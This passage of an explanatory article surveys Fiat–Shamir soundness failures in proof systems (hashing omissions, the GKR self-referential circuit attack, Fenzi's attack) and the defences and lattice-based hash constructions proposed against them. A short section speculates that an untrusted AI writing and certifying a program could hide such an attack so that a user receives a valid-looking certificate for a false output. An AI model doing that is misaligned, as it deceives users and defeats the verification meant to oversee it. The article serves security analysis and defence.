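|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for sumcheck | A few linear equations | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's share of a total that must be zero | A few linear equations | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program, its inputs and outputs, and its starting and final state | Several nonlinear equations | 31 October 2025 |
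| Binius64 | The program's inputs and outputs | One linear condition on hundreds of bits | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | The public inputs | Linear equations | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Summary values for memory reads, memory writes and table lookups | A quadratic equation | 5 March 2026 |

Each repair took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why the bug keeps coming back. Academic papers usually describe the live protocol, in which the verifier obviously has the claim before sending a challenge, and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In large systems built in layers, the programmers of each layer may assume that another layer does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to omit values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover, and random changes to a valid certificate are very unlikely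 to produce a working forgery.

#### Missing messages and ambiguous ones

A hash can cover the claim and still omit one of the prover's messages. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes a case from September 2023, found in an audit of a Plonk verifier for Linea, a blockchain network. The verifier had to check two pieces of evidence in the prover's certificate. It combined the two checks by multiplying the second by a random number u, adding it to the first, and testing whether the resulting equation held.

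This shortcut is sound if u is unpredictable, because two errors will almost never cancel. If the prover knows that u = 5, it can arrange an error of −5 in the first check and 1 in the second, which cancel because −5 + 5 × 1 = 0. Linea's verifier computed u without hashing the two pieces of evidence, so the prover could learn u first and then solve two linear equations for them. The forgery worked essentially every time, for any public input the prover wanted. The maintainers of gnark, the affected software library, published a critical security advisory in October 2023 and changed the code so that u depends on both pieces.

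The omission was easy to make because u comes last and the prover never replies to it. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may mistakenly think such a challenge needs less care.

In 2025, two such omissions came to light in a program that Solana, another blockchain network, uses to check proofs about encrypted account balances. Solana's *Post Mortem* on the first, from May, reports that the hash left out some algebraic components of the proof. Solana Foundation (2025) disclosed the second in June and said that an attacker could have used it to create unlimited confidential tokens or drain a user's confidential balance. According to zkSecurity, the firm that discovered the second omission, the missing component was a kind of challenge. The program used a proof that at least one of two claims holds, and in such proofs the prover supplies part of the challenge. Challenges normally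 come from the verifier, so it was easy to overlook that this part also had to go into the hash.

Hashing everything is not enough if two different conversations can put the hash function into the same internal state, because the prover can then learn the challenges for one and send the other. Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, had this fault until a patch in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026), the official record of the bug, says that a prover could craft different conversations that led to the same challenges. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026) gives the rule that Plonky3 broke, which is that different sequences of values must put the hash function into different internal states.

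### The draft standard

A draft by Orrù and Yun may soon give programmers a common procedure to follow. It is written for the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, which works alongside the internet standards body, the IETF. The fourth and latest revision is dated 2 November 2026. The draft is still a work in progress, and Orrù and Yun intend it to be informational, not a binding standard.

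The recipe computes each challenge from a session identifier, the full claim, and all the prover's messages up to that point. The session identifier names the protocol and the application, so that no one can use a certificate made for one application in another. It may also include a timestamp or similar information if the application has to reject old certificates. The draft does not require this, and one identifier can serve many certificates, so a valid certificate does not by itself show when the prover made it.

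To avoid ambiguity, the draft requires that no value's encoding be the beginning of another's. Its example of the problem is the pair of labels "SV1" and "22", which join to form "SV122", the same string that "SV12" and "2" form.

The draft also tells programmers to hash each message in the same function call that reads it from the certificate or writes it there, so that they can't forget one. OtterSec recommends a similar design but points out that the claim often reaches the verifier separately from the certificate, so a programmer still has to remember to hash it. Binius64 had the bug even though it was built around this design.

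The draft's security claim has also become stricter. The March version of *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) stated that if the interactive proof is sound, then so is the non-interactive one. Taken literally, that would cover the 128 rounds of coin tosses, which a prover can defeat with about 256 hashes. The November version instead requires soundness against state restoration, in a stronger form that also ensures the prover knows a valid secret. The designer must show that a given protocol has this property.

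In return, the draft claims that the certificate is sound in the random oracle model, with a loss that grows with the square of the number of hashes the prover computes. One reason for the square is that Q hashes form about Q²/2 pairs, and each pair is a chance for two conversations to reach the same internal state and so share their later challenges. Both hash functions in the draft keep 256 bits of state that the prover cannot set directly, so a prover would need around 2¹²⁸ hashes to expect such a collision.

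## Are there proof systems that fail whatever hash function is used?

We can prevent the forgeries in the previous section by hashing the missing value or by lowering the error until grinding takes too long. But some proof systems are sound with a live verifier drawing the challenges, and in the random oracle model, yet a cheating prover can defeat them with any real hash function.

A real hash function is a short program, so a prover can include it in the computation that it asks the verifier to check. The random oracle model overlooks this possibility because it replaces the hash function with a truly random function, which has no short description and so can't be written into a program.

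### Protocols designed to fail

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi published the first examples of schemes that fail whatever hash function is used in 1998, using inputs that are programs. Suppose a scheme breaks if someone finds a program text x whose hash equals the output of x when it runs on its own text. With a random oracle that returns 256-bit hashes, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, because each x has at most one output when run on its own text. With a real hash function, the attacker can choose x to be the text of the program that computes the hash. Running x on its own text then gives the hash of x, so the first attempt succeeds.

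Boaz Barak in 2001, and Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai in 2003, designed interactive protocols that become unsound in a similar way after the Fiat–Shamir transform. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, give a toy protocol, based mainly on Barak's, that captures the essence of the known attacks. The prover chooses a program and claims that some private input makes it output a value y. The verifier holds a digest of the program, a short hash that binds the prover to it. The conversation then goes as follows:

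1. The prover commits to the private input.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge of, say, 128 bits.
3. The prover reveals the program and the private input, and the verifier runs the program. It accepts if the output is y, or if the output is a 0 followed by the challenge.

In a live conversation, the second rule does almost no harm. The prover fixes the program and its input before the challenge arrives, so the output matches the challenge with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸. After the transform, the challenge is a hash of the digest, the claim and the commitment. The prover can write a program that computes this hash and outputs a 0 followed by the result. The prover then claims that the output is a string of ones. This is false because the output always starts with 0, but the verifier accepts it every time under the second rule.

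Practitioners largely ignored such examples. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way" (*Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, 2025). He also called the continued use of the transform a leap of faith.

In *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs*, Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues (2019) came closer to practice by studying Joe Kilian's argument system, which nobody had designed to fail. In this system, the prover commits to a probabilistically checkable proof and opens the few bits that the verifier asks for. They found versions that fail with every Fiat–Shamir hash, but at least one component in each was contrived. In one version, they rigged the separate hash function that the prover uses for its commitment so that it also handles certificates about the Fiat–Shamir hash's outputs.

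### What the GKR protocol checks

In January 2025, three cryptographers broke a protocol without rigging any of its components. According to Quanta, the work began when the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned a bounty for attacks on the transform with Poseidon, a popular hash function, and asked Ron Rothblum to review the draft announcement. He replied that cryptographers had known for decades of protocols that fail with every hash function, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of them. He joined two of those cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, to look for a more realistic case.

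*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a system based on the GKR protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The protocol checks computations written as arithmetic circuits, which are layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. The prover claims that some private input makes the circuit output y. In Quanta's example, the circuit is a program that grades homework, the private input is a student's answers, and y is the verdict "correct".

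The live protocol has five steps:

1. The prover and verifier agree on a circuit, and the verifier keeps a digest of it.
2. The prover sends y and a commitment to the private input.
3. The verifier draws a random point r and works out the value at r of a polynomial that encodes y.
4. The two parties run one sumcheck per layer. Each turns a claim about one layer's polynomial into a claim about the next layer's, until only a claim about the input remains.
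5. The prover opens its commitment at the one point that this last claim concerns.

If the output consists of two numbers, its polynomial is the straight line that takes the first value at 0 and the second at 1. Two different lines agree at one point at most, so a random r from a large field almost certainly exposes a false output. Longer outputs need polynomials in more variables.

In the non-interactive version, r is the hash of the digest, y, the commitment and any public input. This is the strong form of the transform, which hashes all of these values.

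### A circuit that computes its own challenge

The attack uses a circuit that always outputs two numbers of the form γ and γ − 1. These can never both be zero, but the prover claims that they are.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the circuit really outputs 37 and 36. The line through these values is 37 − X, while the line for the claimed output is zero everywhere. The two lines agree only at X = 37, so the verifier will miss the false claim if r = 37. In general, it will miss the claim if r equals γ, the circuit's first output.

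The prover can't arrange this by computing r first and then writing it into the circuit. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, the hash covers the circuit, the public input and the private input, so writing the value into any of them produces a new challenge.

The circuit can contain the instructions for computing r rather than the value of r itself. To compute r, the circuit must hash its own digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment to the private input. The digest can't be part of the circuit, because adding it would change the circuit and therefore the digest. But the prover can supply the digest as the private input.

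The prover writes the circuit, computes its digest, uses that digest as the private input, commits to it, and hashes the result to get r. No step depends on a later one. When the circuit runs on this input, it recomputes the same commitment and hash, so γ equals r. The claim that the output's polynomial is zero at r is therefore true, and the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly. The forgery succeeds every time, without grinding.

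In the earlier sumcheck forgery, the prover chose a false polynomial to fit a known challenge. Here the false output is fixed at (0, 0), and the circuit computes a true output that agrees with it at the point tested.

The attack works for any hash function and any commitment scheme of the required kind, but the circuit must be deep enough to compute both. Khovratovich and colleagues prove that the system loses adaptive soundness once it allows circuits slightly deeper than the commitment and the hash combined. The prover must also know both functions in full, including any random parameters, before it writes the circuit.

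For every hash function, the system fails at some depth, but a hash function chosen after the depth is fixed may still be safe. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2021) built a hash family for which a version of GKR with no committed private input is sound, assuming that a well-studied lattice problem is very hard.

### Hiding the flaw in a useful program

Circuits that compute the proof system's own hash are common, though they may look suspicious. Green's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains that many systems use recursive proofs, in which one certificate proves that the prover has checked another. The checking program has to recompute the challenges, so it contains the hash function. The random oracle model gives no assurance about such systems, because a random oracle can't be written into a program.

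Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to hide the attack in a circuit that does something useful. Given almost any circuit C, an input and a desired output y*, they construct a second circuit, C*, that gives the same output as C on every input. They then produce a certificate that some private input makes C* output y*, and the verifier accepts it. The private input must have room for the digest, and C* must be deeper than C because it has to compute a commitment and a series of hashes.

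C* first computes the output y that C would give. It then passes y through a selector, which takes two more numbers, a and b, and outputs

(a − b) × (y − y*) + y*.

If a − b = 1, the selector outputs y, and if a = b, it outputs y*. C* always sets a to γ and b to γ − 1, so the selector always outputs y. The prover pretends that a and b were both zero, which would have produced y*. These zeros are consistent with the false output, so the verifier's checks pass until the protocol reaches the layer that holds a and b. The verifier then tests that layer at a single point, and the pretended values agree with the real ones there if the point's first coordinate is γ. C* computes γ by simulating this part of the protocol, including the hashes.

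Neither testing C* nor formally proving that it computes the right function can reveal the problem, because C* does compute the right function. In Quanta's example, the altered program gives every student the same grade as the original, yet a student can use it to certify wrong answers as "correct". Soundness therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the circuit as well as on what it computes. Reading the circuit could expose the flaw, but Khovratovich and colleagues warn that software for scrambling programs makes this hard.

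#### Circuits chosen in advance

A verifier might respond by approving only circuits that contain neither the hash function nor the commitment scheme. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch two attacks that this rule would not stop. Both use a universal circuit, which runs whatever program it finds in its private input. These attacks work even if the verifier chose the circuit before anyone chose the hash function, so the system can lose non-adaptive soundness as well.

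One of the circuits simulates any program for a limited number of steps. The prover supplies a program that computes the challenge. To do this, the program needs its own text, which it can obtain with the technique used in quines, programs that print their own source code. The attack works for every hash function and commitment scheme below a chosen level of complexity, but it requires an impractically deep circuit.

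The other circuit runs only GKR circuits, which makes the attack more efficient. It relies on the fact that, in some commitment schemes, the commitment to two pieces of data together is the sum of the commitments to each. The prover commits to its program first and puts that commitment in the data that the program reads. The program can then compute the commitment to the data, add the two commitments, and hash the total. Khovratovich and colleagues had no direct attack on FRI, a popular family of commitment schemes without this property. But many systems that use FRI commit to several pieces of data separately, and the attack works on those.

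Some uses of GKR seem to be safe. Many proof systems use the protocol only for a small fixed task, such as multiplying a long list of numbers. The circuit for such a task has one simple standard form, so an attacker can't hide a hash computation in it.

### How serious is the attack?

The attack threatened at least one deployed system, Polyhedra's Expander software, which uses this kind of proof. Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra about the attack before publishing it, and the company quickly released a patch based on their suggestions. OtterSec later reported a separate bug in Expander involving missing public inputs.

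The main suggestion is to ensure that the permitted circuits can't compute the hash function. A designer can make the hash deeper, for example by applying it several times, or have the prover commit to some of the values inside the computation, which breaks a deep circuit into shallower parts. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems with these protections, but they say whether the protections work is an open question.

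Experts disagree about the practical danger. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because he still considers the situation highly contrived. He says the result makes general security proofs for the transform impossible. The protocols of 2001 and 2003 had already ruled out a proof that covers every protocol. The new result shows that excluding artificial protocols isn't enough to make a general proof possible.

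Justin Thaler told Quanta that, in the near term, he worried more about implementation bugs. He said people are unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part, because other programs for the same task would probably be more efficient. The six bugs that OtterSec described in 2026 support his view, since none of those forgeries required a specially built circuit.

Canetti and Eylon Yogev were more concerned. Canetti pointed out that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip in the malicious part. Yogev thought thieves could easily adapt the attack to steal money. The disagreement is mainly about whether an attacker can get its own program accepted, since nobody disputes that the forgery works once the program is accepted.

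### Claims that a program generates

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested that GKR is vulnerable partly because the prover commits to its private input but not to the circuit's intermediate values, so the circuit can evaluate the hash without leaving a committed record. They warned that systems without this feature might have other weaknesses.

In August 2026, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) described an attack on such systems that applies when a program generates the claim. Many modern proof systems accept a program and convert it into a long list of equations. The prover then shows that it knows values that satisfy them all. If the conversion is expressive enough, a prover that controls the program's code can get a false claim accepted. The attack works on variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, even though their provers commit to all the values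 in the computation.

A toy system with one unknown shows how this can happen. Suppose the program generates two equations, x = 6 and x = 0, which contradict each other. The prover has committed to x = 1, which satisfies neither. The verifier combines the equations using a challenge r, as Linea's verifier did with its two checks, and tests only whether

(x − 6) + r × (x − 0) = 0.

For x = 1, this holds only if r = 5, so an unpredictable r would almost certainly expose the lie.

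Suppose that r is a hash of the program and the commitment. The prover can write a program that computes r from its own text and the commitment to x = 1, and generates the equations x = 1 + r and x = 0. If the hash is 5, these are the two equations above. Whatever the hash is, the equations contradict each other and the check passes. The hash covers the program, but the equations the program produces can depend on the challenge. Fenzi's attack applies more widely, to any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare a conversation that the verifier will accept before anything binds that conversation to the statement.

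The repair computes the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program. The program in the example would then have to include r in an equation before r was computed, and changing the equation would change r. Fenzi proves that the repaired system is as sound as the underlying proof system is on equations not generated by a program. The repair removes the weakness that the program introduced, but the proof doesn't establish that the underlying system is sound with a real hash function.

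### Making the challenge too hard to compute

Making the hash harder to compute than the circuit has an awkward side effect, because the verifier has to compute the hash too. Checking the certificate would then take more work than running the circuit, which defeats the purpose of having one. Arnon and Yogev avoid this with an altered transform, which they call XFS. It uses a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but little time to check:

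1. The prover hashes the claim and its first message to get a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle.
3. It hashes the claim, the first message and the solution to get the challenge.
4. It computes its reply and includes the solution in the certificate.

The puzzle must take more steps to solve than the circuit has gates, so the circuit can work out what the puzzle is but is too small to solve it. The prover has time to solve the puzzle but can't pass the solution to the circuit, because it committed to the circuit and all its inputs before it learned the puzzle. XFS doesn't rely on detecting malicious circuits, so scrambling the circuit gives the prover no advantage.

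In Arnon and Yogev's puzzle, the prover builds a large tree of hashes and then opens a random sample of its leaves. For a tree that takes about a billion hashes to build, checking 128 leaves takes only about 4,000. A solver that has done no more than a quarter of the work since learning the puzzle has a negligible chance of passing. The kind of puzzle that Bitcoin uses would not be suitable, because a single guess can succeed. Bitcoin miners look for an input whose hash starts with many zeros. If that takes a billion attempts on average, a circuit that makes one guess has a one in a billion chance of success, which is far too high for cryptography.

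Arnon and Yogev prove XFS sound in a modified random oracle model, in which the circuit can also query the oracle. The known attacks on the standard transform with a real hash function also work in this model. The theorem covers only three-message protocols that meet several conditions. For example, the digest must bind the prover to the circuit, and the prover's first message, together with a record of its hash queries, must determine the private input.

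GKR doesn't meet the conditions because it has many rounds and its verifier relies on a short description of the circuit, which can't exist if the circuit contains a random oracle. Arnon and Yogev argue that XFS should still block the 2025 attack because the attack doesn't use the short description, but they offer this as evidence, not proof. XFS also doesn't protect the rigged commitment of Bartusek and colleagues or one version of Barak's protocol, which would need an impractically hard puzzle. A new kind of attack might exploit the internal structure of a real hash function, which the model leaves out.

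Longfellow, a GKR-based proof system from Google, combines several of these defences. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, report that it checks one specific computation, so a prover can't submit its own circuit. Its hash function is also deeper than the circuit and has more gates. Instead of a puzzle, Longfellow adds a long run of zeros, proportional to the length of the conversation, to the hash input. This also slows the verifier, but the designers can accept that because the verifier's speed doesn't limit the system. Cascudo and colleagues, who include Yogev, judge these measures adequate, though they still model the hash as a random oracle in their soundness theorem for the non-interactive version.

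### When the AI writes the program

All of these attacks, except those on the artificial protocols, require the prover to supply the program being checked, or at least code that the program runs. It therefore matters who wrote the program when an untrusted AI provides the certificate.

Certificates for a language model's answers usually give the model no such control. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that Fenzi helped to develop. The company that provides a model commits to it in advance, then proves that each response came from that model. The proof is about the company's computation, not a program that the model wrote in response to a question.

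An AI that writes a program, runs it and certifies the output has much more freedom, because it can study the hash function before it writes the code, as the prover does in the attack on adaptive soundness. The user may check that the program meets its specification, perhaps with a proof in Lean, but Khovratovich and colleagues' second circuit would pass that check, leaving the user with a correct program and a certificate for an output that the program never produces.

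If users write the program themselves, or choose it before the AI is involved, the AI can't build a flaw into it. But if that program runs code that the AI supplies as data, the AI can still put the attacking program in the data, as in the attacks on universal circuits.

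## Can a hash function be proved good enough?

No hash function makes the Fiat–Shamir transform sound for every protocol, but one could still be good enough for a particular protocol. Lombardi (2022), in *Provable Instantiations of Correlation Intractability and the Fiat-Shamir Heuristic*, notes that for over thirty years cryptographers had no proof that the transform was secure in even one non-trivial case. They eventually found proofs by identifying the property that the hash function needs, called correlation intractability, and building hash functions that have it if certain mathematical problems are hard.

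### What the hash function has to prevent

Correlation intractability is a property of a family of hash functions Hₖ, one for each key k. A trusted party draws k at random and publishes it in the common reference string, and everyone uses Hₖ. A relation R is a set of input-output pairs (x, y). The family is correlation intractable for R if no efficient algorithm, given k, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input x for which (x, Hₖ(x)) is in R. The definition therefore allows for a prover that knows exactly how its challenges are computed and computes as many of them as it has time for.

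The relation R has to be sparse, meaning that for every input x, only a tiny fraction of possible outputs y give a pair (x, y) in R. If half the outputs did, an attacker would need only two attempts on average to find such a pair, even with a truly random function.

The relation must also be chosen before the key. For any single function H, the relation of all pairs (x, H(x)) is sparse, yet every input satisfies it. Drawing the key afterwards removes this problem, but an attacker who receives the key k can still hash k itself and satisfy the sparse relation that pairs each possible key k with Hₖ(k). If keys are short enough to serve as inputs, no family is therefore correlation intractable for all sparse relations. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved this in 1998, when they introduced the property. Because of this result, cryptographers try to cover only the relations that arise in particular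 protocols.

In a three-message proof of a false claim, a challenge is "bad" for a given first message if some reply would make the verifier accept. A proof is sound against any prover, however powerful, so for each first message the fraction of bad challenges is at most the soundness error ε. If ε is tiny, the pairs of a first message and a challenge that is bad for it form a sparse relation. To forge a certificate, the prover must find a first message that hashes to a challenge that is bad for that message. No efficient prover can do this if the hash family is correlation intractable for this relation.

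In the Chaum–Pedersen example, the false claim has only one bad challenge, a − b, for the commitments A = 2ᵃ and B = 3ᵇ. There are only 11 possible challenges, so a forger would soon succeed with any hash function. In a real system, the fraction of bad challenges could be one in 2²⁵⁶.

The same reasoning fails for arguments, which are sound only because the prover lacks the computing power to find replies that would make the verifier accept a false claim. Those replies still exist, and their existence is enough to make a challenge bad. In Kilian's system, for example, the commitment is much shorter than the probabilistically checkable proof it stands for, so many proofs share one commitment. A prover with unlimited computing power could open the commitment to whichever values suited the challenge, so practically every challenge is bad and the relation is not sparse.

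### Protocols with many rounds

In a longer protocol, it is less obvious which challenges are bad, because a prover that gets a lucky challenge early on may still fail later. Canetti and colleagues solved this with a definition called round-by-round soundness. It requires a way of labelling some unfinished conversations as "doomed", subject to these rules:

- Every conversation about a false claim is doomed at the start.
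- If a conversation is doomed, then whatever the prover sends next, at most a tiny fraction ε of the possible challenges end the doom.
- The verifier rejects every finished conversation that is still doomed.

In sumcheck, a conversation is doomed while the current total is false. In the earlier example, where the prover sent 4x + 5 instead of 5x + 2, the conversation stops being doomed only if the challenge is 3. The number of such challenges for a false polynomial never exceeds its degree limit. If the total is still false after the last round, the verifier discovers this when it evaluates g.

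A certificate for a false claim starts in a doomed state and can pass only if some round's challenge moves it out of that state. This happens only if the conversation so far, including the prover's message in that round, hashes to a bad challenge. A hash family that is correlation intractable for each round's relation rules this out, however many times the prover rewrites its messages.

The definition correctly excludes the protocol with 128 successive coin tosses. Each outcome of a toss makes up half of the possible challenges. If ε were below 1/2, neither outcome could take a conversation out of the doomed state, so even one in which the prover won every toss would stay doomed. But the verifier accepts that conversation, so ε must be at least 1/2. Round-by-round soundness also implies the soundness against state restoration that the draft standard requires, but not the draft's stronger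 condition that the prover know a secret.

### Two problems about lattices

Most of the hash functions with security proofs rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the solver receives a matrix A of random numbers modulo q and has to find a list r of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that Ar = 0 modulo q. In a tiny version, the solver needs small numbers x, y and z such that 57x + 26y + 38z is a multiple of 101. One answer is x = 2, y = −1 and z = 3, which gives 202. Trial and error is enough here, but nobody knows a fast method when the same short list has to satisfy hundreds of such equations.

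Learning with errors (LWE) also starts from linear equations modulo q, but each right-hand side includes a small random error. The solver has to find the unknowns or, in another version, only distinguish the noisy equations from random numbers. The elimination method taught in schools would solve the equations quickly if they had no errors, but each elimination step enlarges the errors until they hide the answer. In "plain" LWE, the coefficients are random. Many practical systems use structured versions, whose coefficients repeat in a regular way, because these need less storage and computation.

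### Hiding a function in the key

The constructions are simplest for protocols in which each first message has at most one bad challenge and a function f computes it quickly. In the Chaum–Pedersen protocol, computing a − b from A and B would require finding discrete logarithms, which is slow in real systems. Cryptographers therefore prefer protocols in which the prover commits to values by encrypting them. Anyone with the decryption key could read those values and work out the bad challenge. The prover doesn't have this key, but the proof of soundness can use it.

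Peikert and Shiehian (2019), in *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors*, describe an elegant construction that Canetti and colleagues published the same year. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The hash key contains an encrypted dummy function D and an encrypted copy of the decryption key. To hash x, one works entirely on encrypted data:

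1. Compute D(x).
2. Treat D(x) as if it were itself a ciphertext, and decrypt it.
3. Flip the result, turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0.

The hash is the resulting ciphertext. The dummy function is there only to fill the space where the security proof puts f.

Suppose someone replaces the dummy D with f. The hash of x is then an encryption of the opposite of whatever f(x) decrypts to. If x were a forging input, its hash would equal the bad challenge f(x), so f(x) would decrypt to the opposite of what it decrypts to. That is impossible, so no forging input exists after the swap. A forger who succeeded with D would therefore fail with f, and anyone could use this difference to detect which one the ciphertext contained. The encryption is supposed to prevent that, so the forger cannot have succeeded with D either.

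This argument requires f to be fast, because detecting the swap means checking whether the forger's hash equals f(x). The construction also assumes that the encryption stays secure when an encrypted copy of its own key is public. Cryptographers do not know how to derive this assumption from LWE.

#### The version based on plain LWE

Peikert and Shiehian removed that assumption by replacing the encryption with a commitment that nobody needs to decrypt. In simplified form, a commitment to a list of numbers v is c = Ar + v modulo q, where A is a public matrix and r is a secret list of small numbers. The hash key is a commitment to a dummy function D. Anyone can convert it into a commitment to D(x), where D(x) is packed into a list of numbers modulo q. The hash of x is this second commitment written in binary.

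Again, suppose f replaces D. If a forger finds an input that hashes to its bad challenge f(x), the commitment c is the same as the value v inside it. Since c = Ar + v, this means that Ar = 0. The party that made the key knows the secret numbers in the original commitment and can use them to calculate r. So a successful forger would give that party a solution to SIS. (A standard technique ensures that r isn't all zeros.)

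A small change removes all forging inputs. The hash now adds about q/2 to the last number of the commitment, and the last row of A is secretly a combination of the other rows plus small errors, as in LWE. For a forging input, Ar would have to be zero in every row except the last and −q/2 in the last. But if the other rows give zero, their combination also gives zero, and the last row gives only the small errors multiplied by the small numbers in r. With q = 101, for example, those products might sum to between −10 and 10, so they could not reach −50. Under the LWE assumption, a forger can't distinguish this matrix from a random one.

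A deeper circuit for f requires larger numbers, and q grows exponentially with the depth. Peikert and Shiehian handle functions that need deep circuits by encrypting f with a homomorphic scheme. The user evaluates the encrypted function on x and hashes the resulting ciphertext. That ciphertext decrypts to f(x), so a hash equal to f(x) would also equal the decryption of its own input. A hash family that is correlation intractable for the decryption function alone prevents this, and decryption needs only a shallow circuit.

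### What each assumption has achieved

The early hash families gave zero-knowledge certificates, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2018, Canetti and colleagues obtained them for every claim that a problem has a solution, as long as solutions are easy to check, but relied on very strong assumptions, such as that no polynomial-time attack on a version of LWE does essentially better than guessing. Their 2019 paper could use the assumption about encrypted keys instead, and Peikert and Shiehian needed only plain LWE. None of these results was aimed at making certificates short.

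Jawale, Kalai and colleagues applied the transform to GKR in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, which gave short certificates for long computations. Their result covers circuits with a simple, regular description. For a circuit with S gates, D layers and an input of length N, the certificate has length about D and the verifier takes about D + N steps, ignoring factors that grow only with powers of log S. If a circuit is very large but has few layers, checking the certificate therefore takes far less work than running the circuit.

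Sumcheck was an obstacle for Jawale and colleagues because finding the bad challenges for a false polynomial requires comparing it with the honest one, which is a sum over possibly billions of terms. To handle such protocols, they introduced a new type of correlation-intractable hash family, called "lossy". They also needed a stronger assumption, that LWE resists even attackers who run for sub-exponential time. This usually means that, for some positive δ, no attack on a problem with n unknowns succeeds in 2^(n^δ) steps.

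In 2021, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin extended short certificates to every polynomial-time computation, including deep ones, assuming LWE is hard. The certificates cover only claims that a given program produces a given output on a public input. Their system is an argument, because a short commitment can't bind an all-powerful prover to the entire record of a long computation. But the security proof uses a key that makes the commitment bind even such a prover at a few hidden positions, and the reasoning for proofs then applies there. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude in *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* that most known successes with arguments work because the arguments behave like proofs in this way. The few exceptions include some simple protocols for proving one's identity.

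### Barriers to a general result

In 2013 Nir Bitansky and colleagues found a barrier that applies even to proofs. Virtually no standard assumption is enough to show, by a black-box security proof, that a single hash family makes the transform sound for every three-message public-coin proof. A black-box security proof runs the forger as a subroutine and uses only its inputs and outputs. The results above avoid the barrier because they don't rely on one hash family for every protocol. For example, the size of Peikert and Shiehian's key depends on the protocol.

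The dummy function has to be as large as the bad-challenge function that replaces it in the security proof, so a larger bad-challenge function means a larger key and a slower hash. A designer therefore can't use one hash function for all protocols in the way that programmers use SHA-256.

In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs found a barrier to proving SNARGs adaptively sound for claims that some private input makes a program produce a given output. A SNARG's certificate is so short that it reveals little about the private input. They showed that a forger with unlimited computing power could therefore output false claims with certificates that no efficient algorithm could distinguish from true claims with honest certificates.

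Suppose a black-box security proof used this forger to break LWE. Someone could replace the forger with an efficient program that makes up true claims and certifies them honestly. The procedure in the security proof couldn't distinguish the two, so it would still break LWE, now without a forger. So if LWE holds, no such security proof exists. The same argument applies to any assumption that can be stated as a game with an efficient referee, which covers nearly all the standard ones. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin avoid this barrier because their claims have no private input, so a security proof can check whether a claim is false by running the computation.

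### Progress in 2025 and 2026

*Correlation Intractability for all Batched Relations* (Abram, Malavolta and Roy, 2026) builds the first hash family whose complexity doesn't depend on that of the relation, assuming that a variant of SIS is hard. The family covers protocols that run many copies in parallel, where the bad challenge in each copy depends only on that copy's messages, however long it takes to compute. For example, it covers suitable repetitions of the Chaum–Pedersen protocol, even though their bad challenges depend on discrete logarithms.

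Their result implies that repeating a three-message proof in parallel can't preserve zero knowledge for hard problems, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Chen, Chen and colleagues outline why. In a zero-knowledge protocol, a program called a simulator can produce a convincing conversation without the secret, even for a verifier that computes its challenge by hashing the first message. That conversation is a Fiat–Shamir certificate, so if the transform is sound, the simulator must fail on false claims. Anyone could then run the simulator to check whether a claim is true.

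*Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) made progress on claims with a private input. Micali's SNARG applies the transform to Kilian's system, in which an all-powerful prover can open the short commitment in many ways. Guan and Yogev use a special proof that has a "shadow", a short digest that is enough to determine whether the verifier will accept. Their commitment binds even an all-powerful prover to the shadow, though not to the whole proof. This makes bad challenges rare again, so an LWE-based hash can be used to avoid them.

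The result gives non-adaptive soundness, so it covers only claims fixed before the public string is chosen. So far, Guan and Yogev can build the special commitment only from strong assumptions. Still, the construction shows that no attack on Micali's SNARG, including those Bartusek and colleagues found on contrived versions, can work for every choice of components.

Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) propose a different SNARG for claims with a private input, also with non-adaptive soundness, in *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*. They prove it sound assuming LWE and a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers. The conjecture isn't about computational hardness, so a mathematician could prove or disprove it. Their security proof uses more than the forger's inputs and outputs, so the Gentry–Wichs barrier doesn't apply to it.

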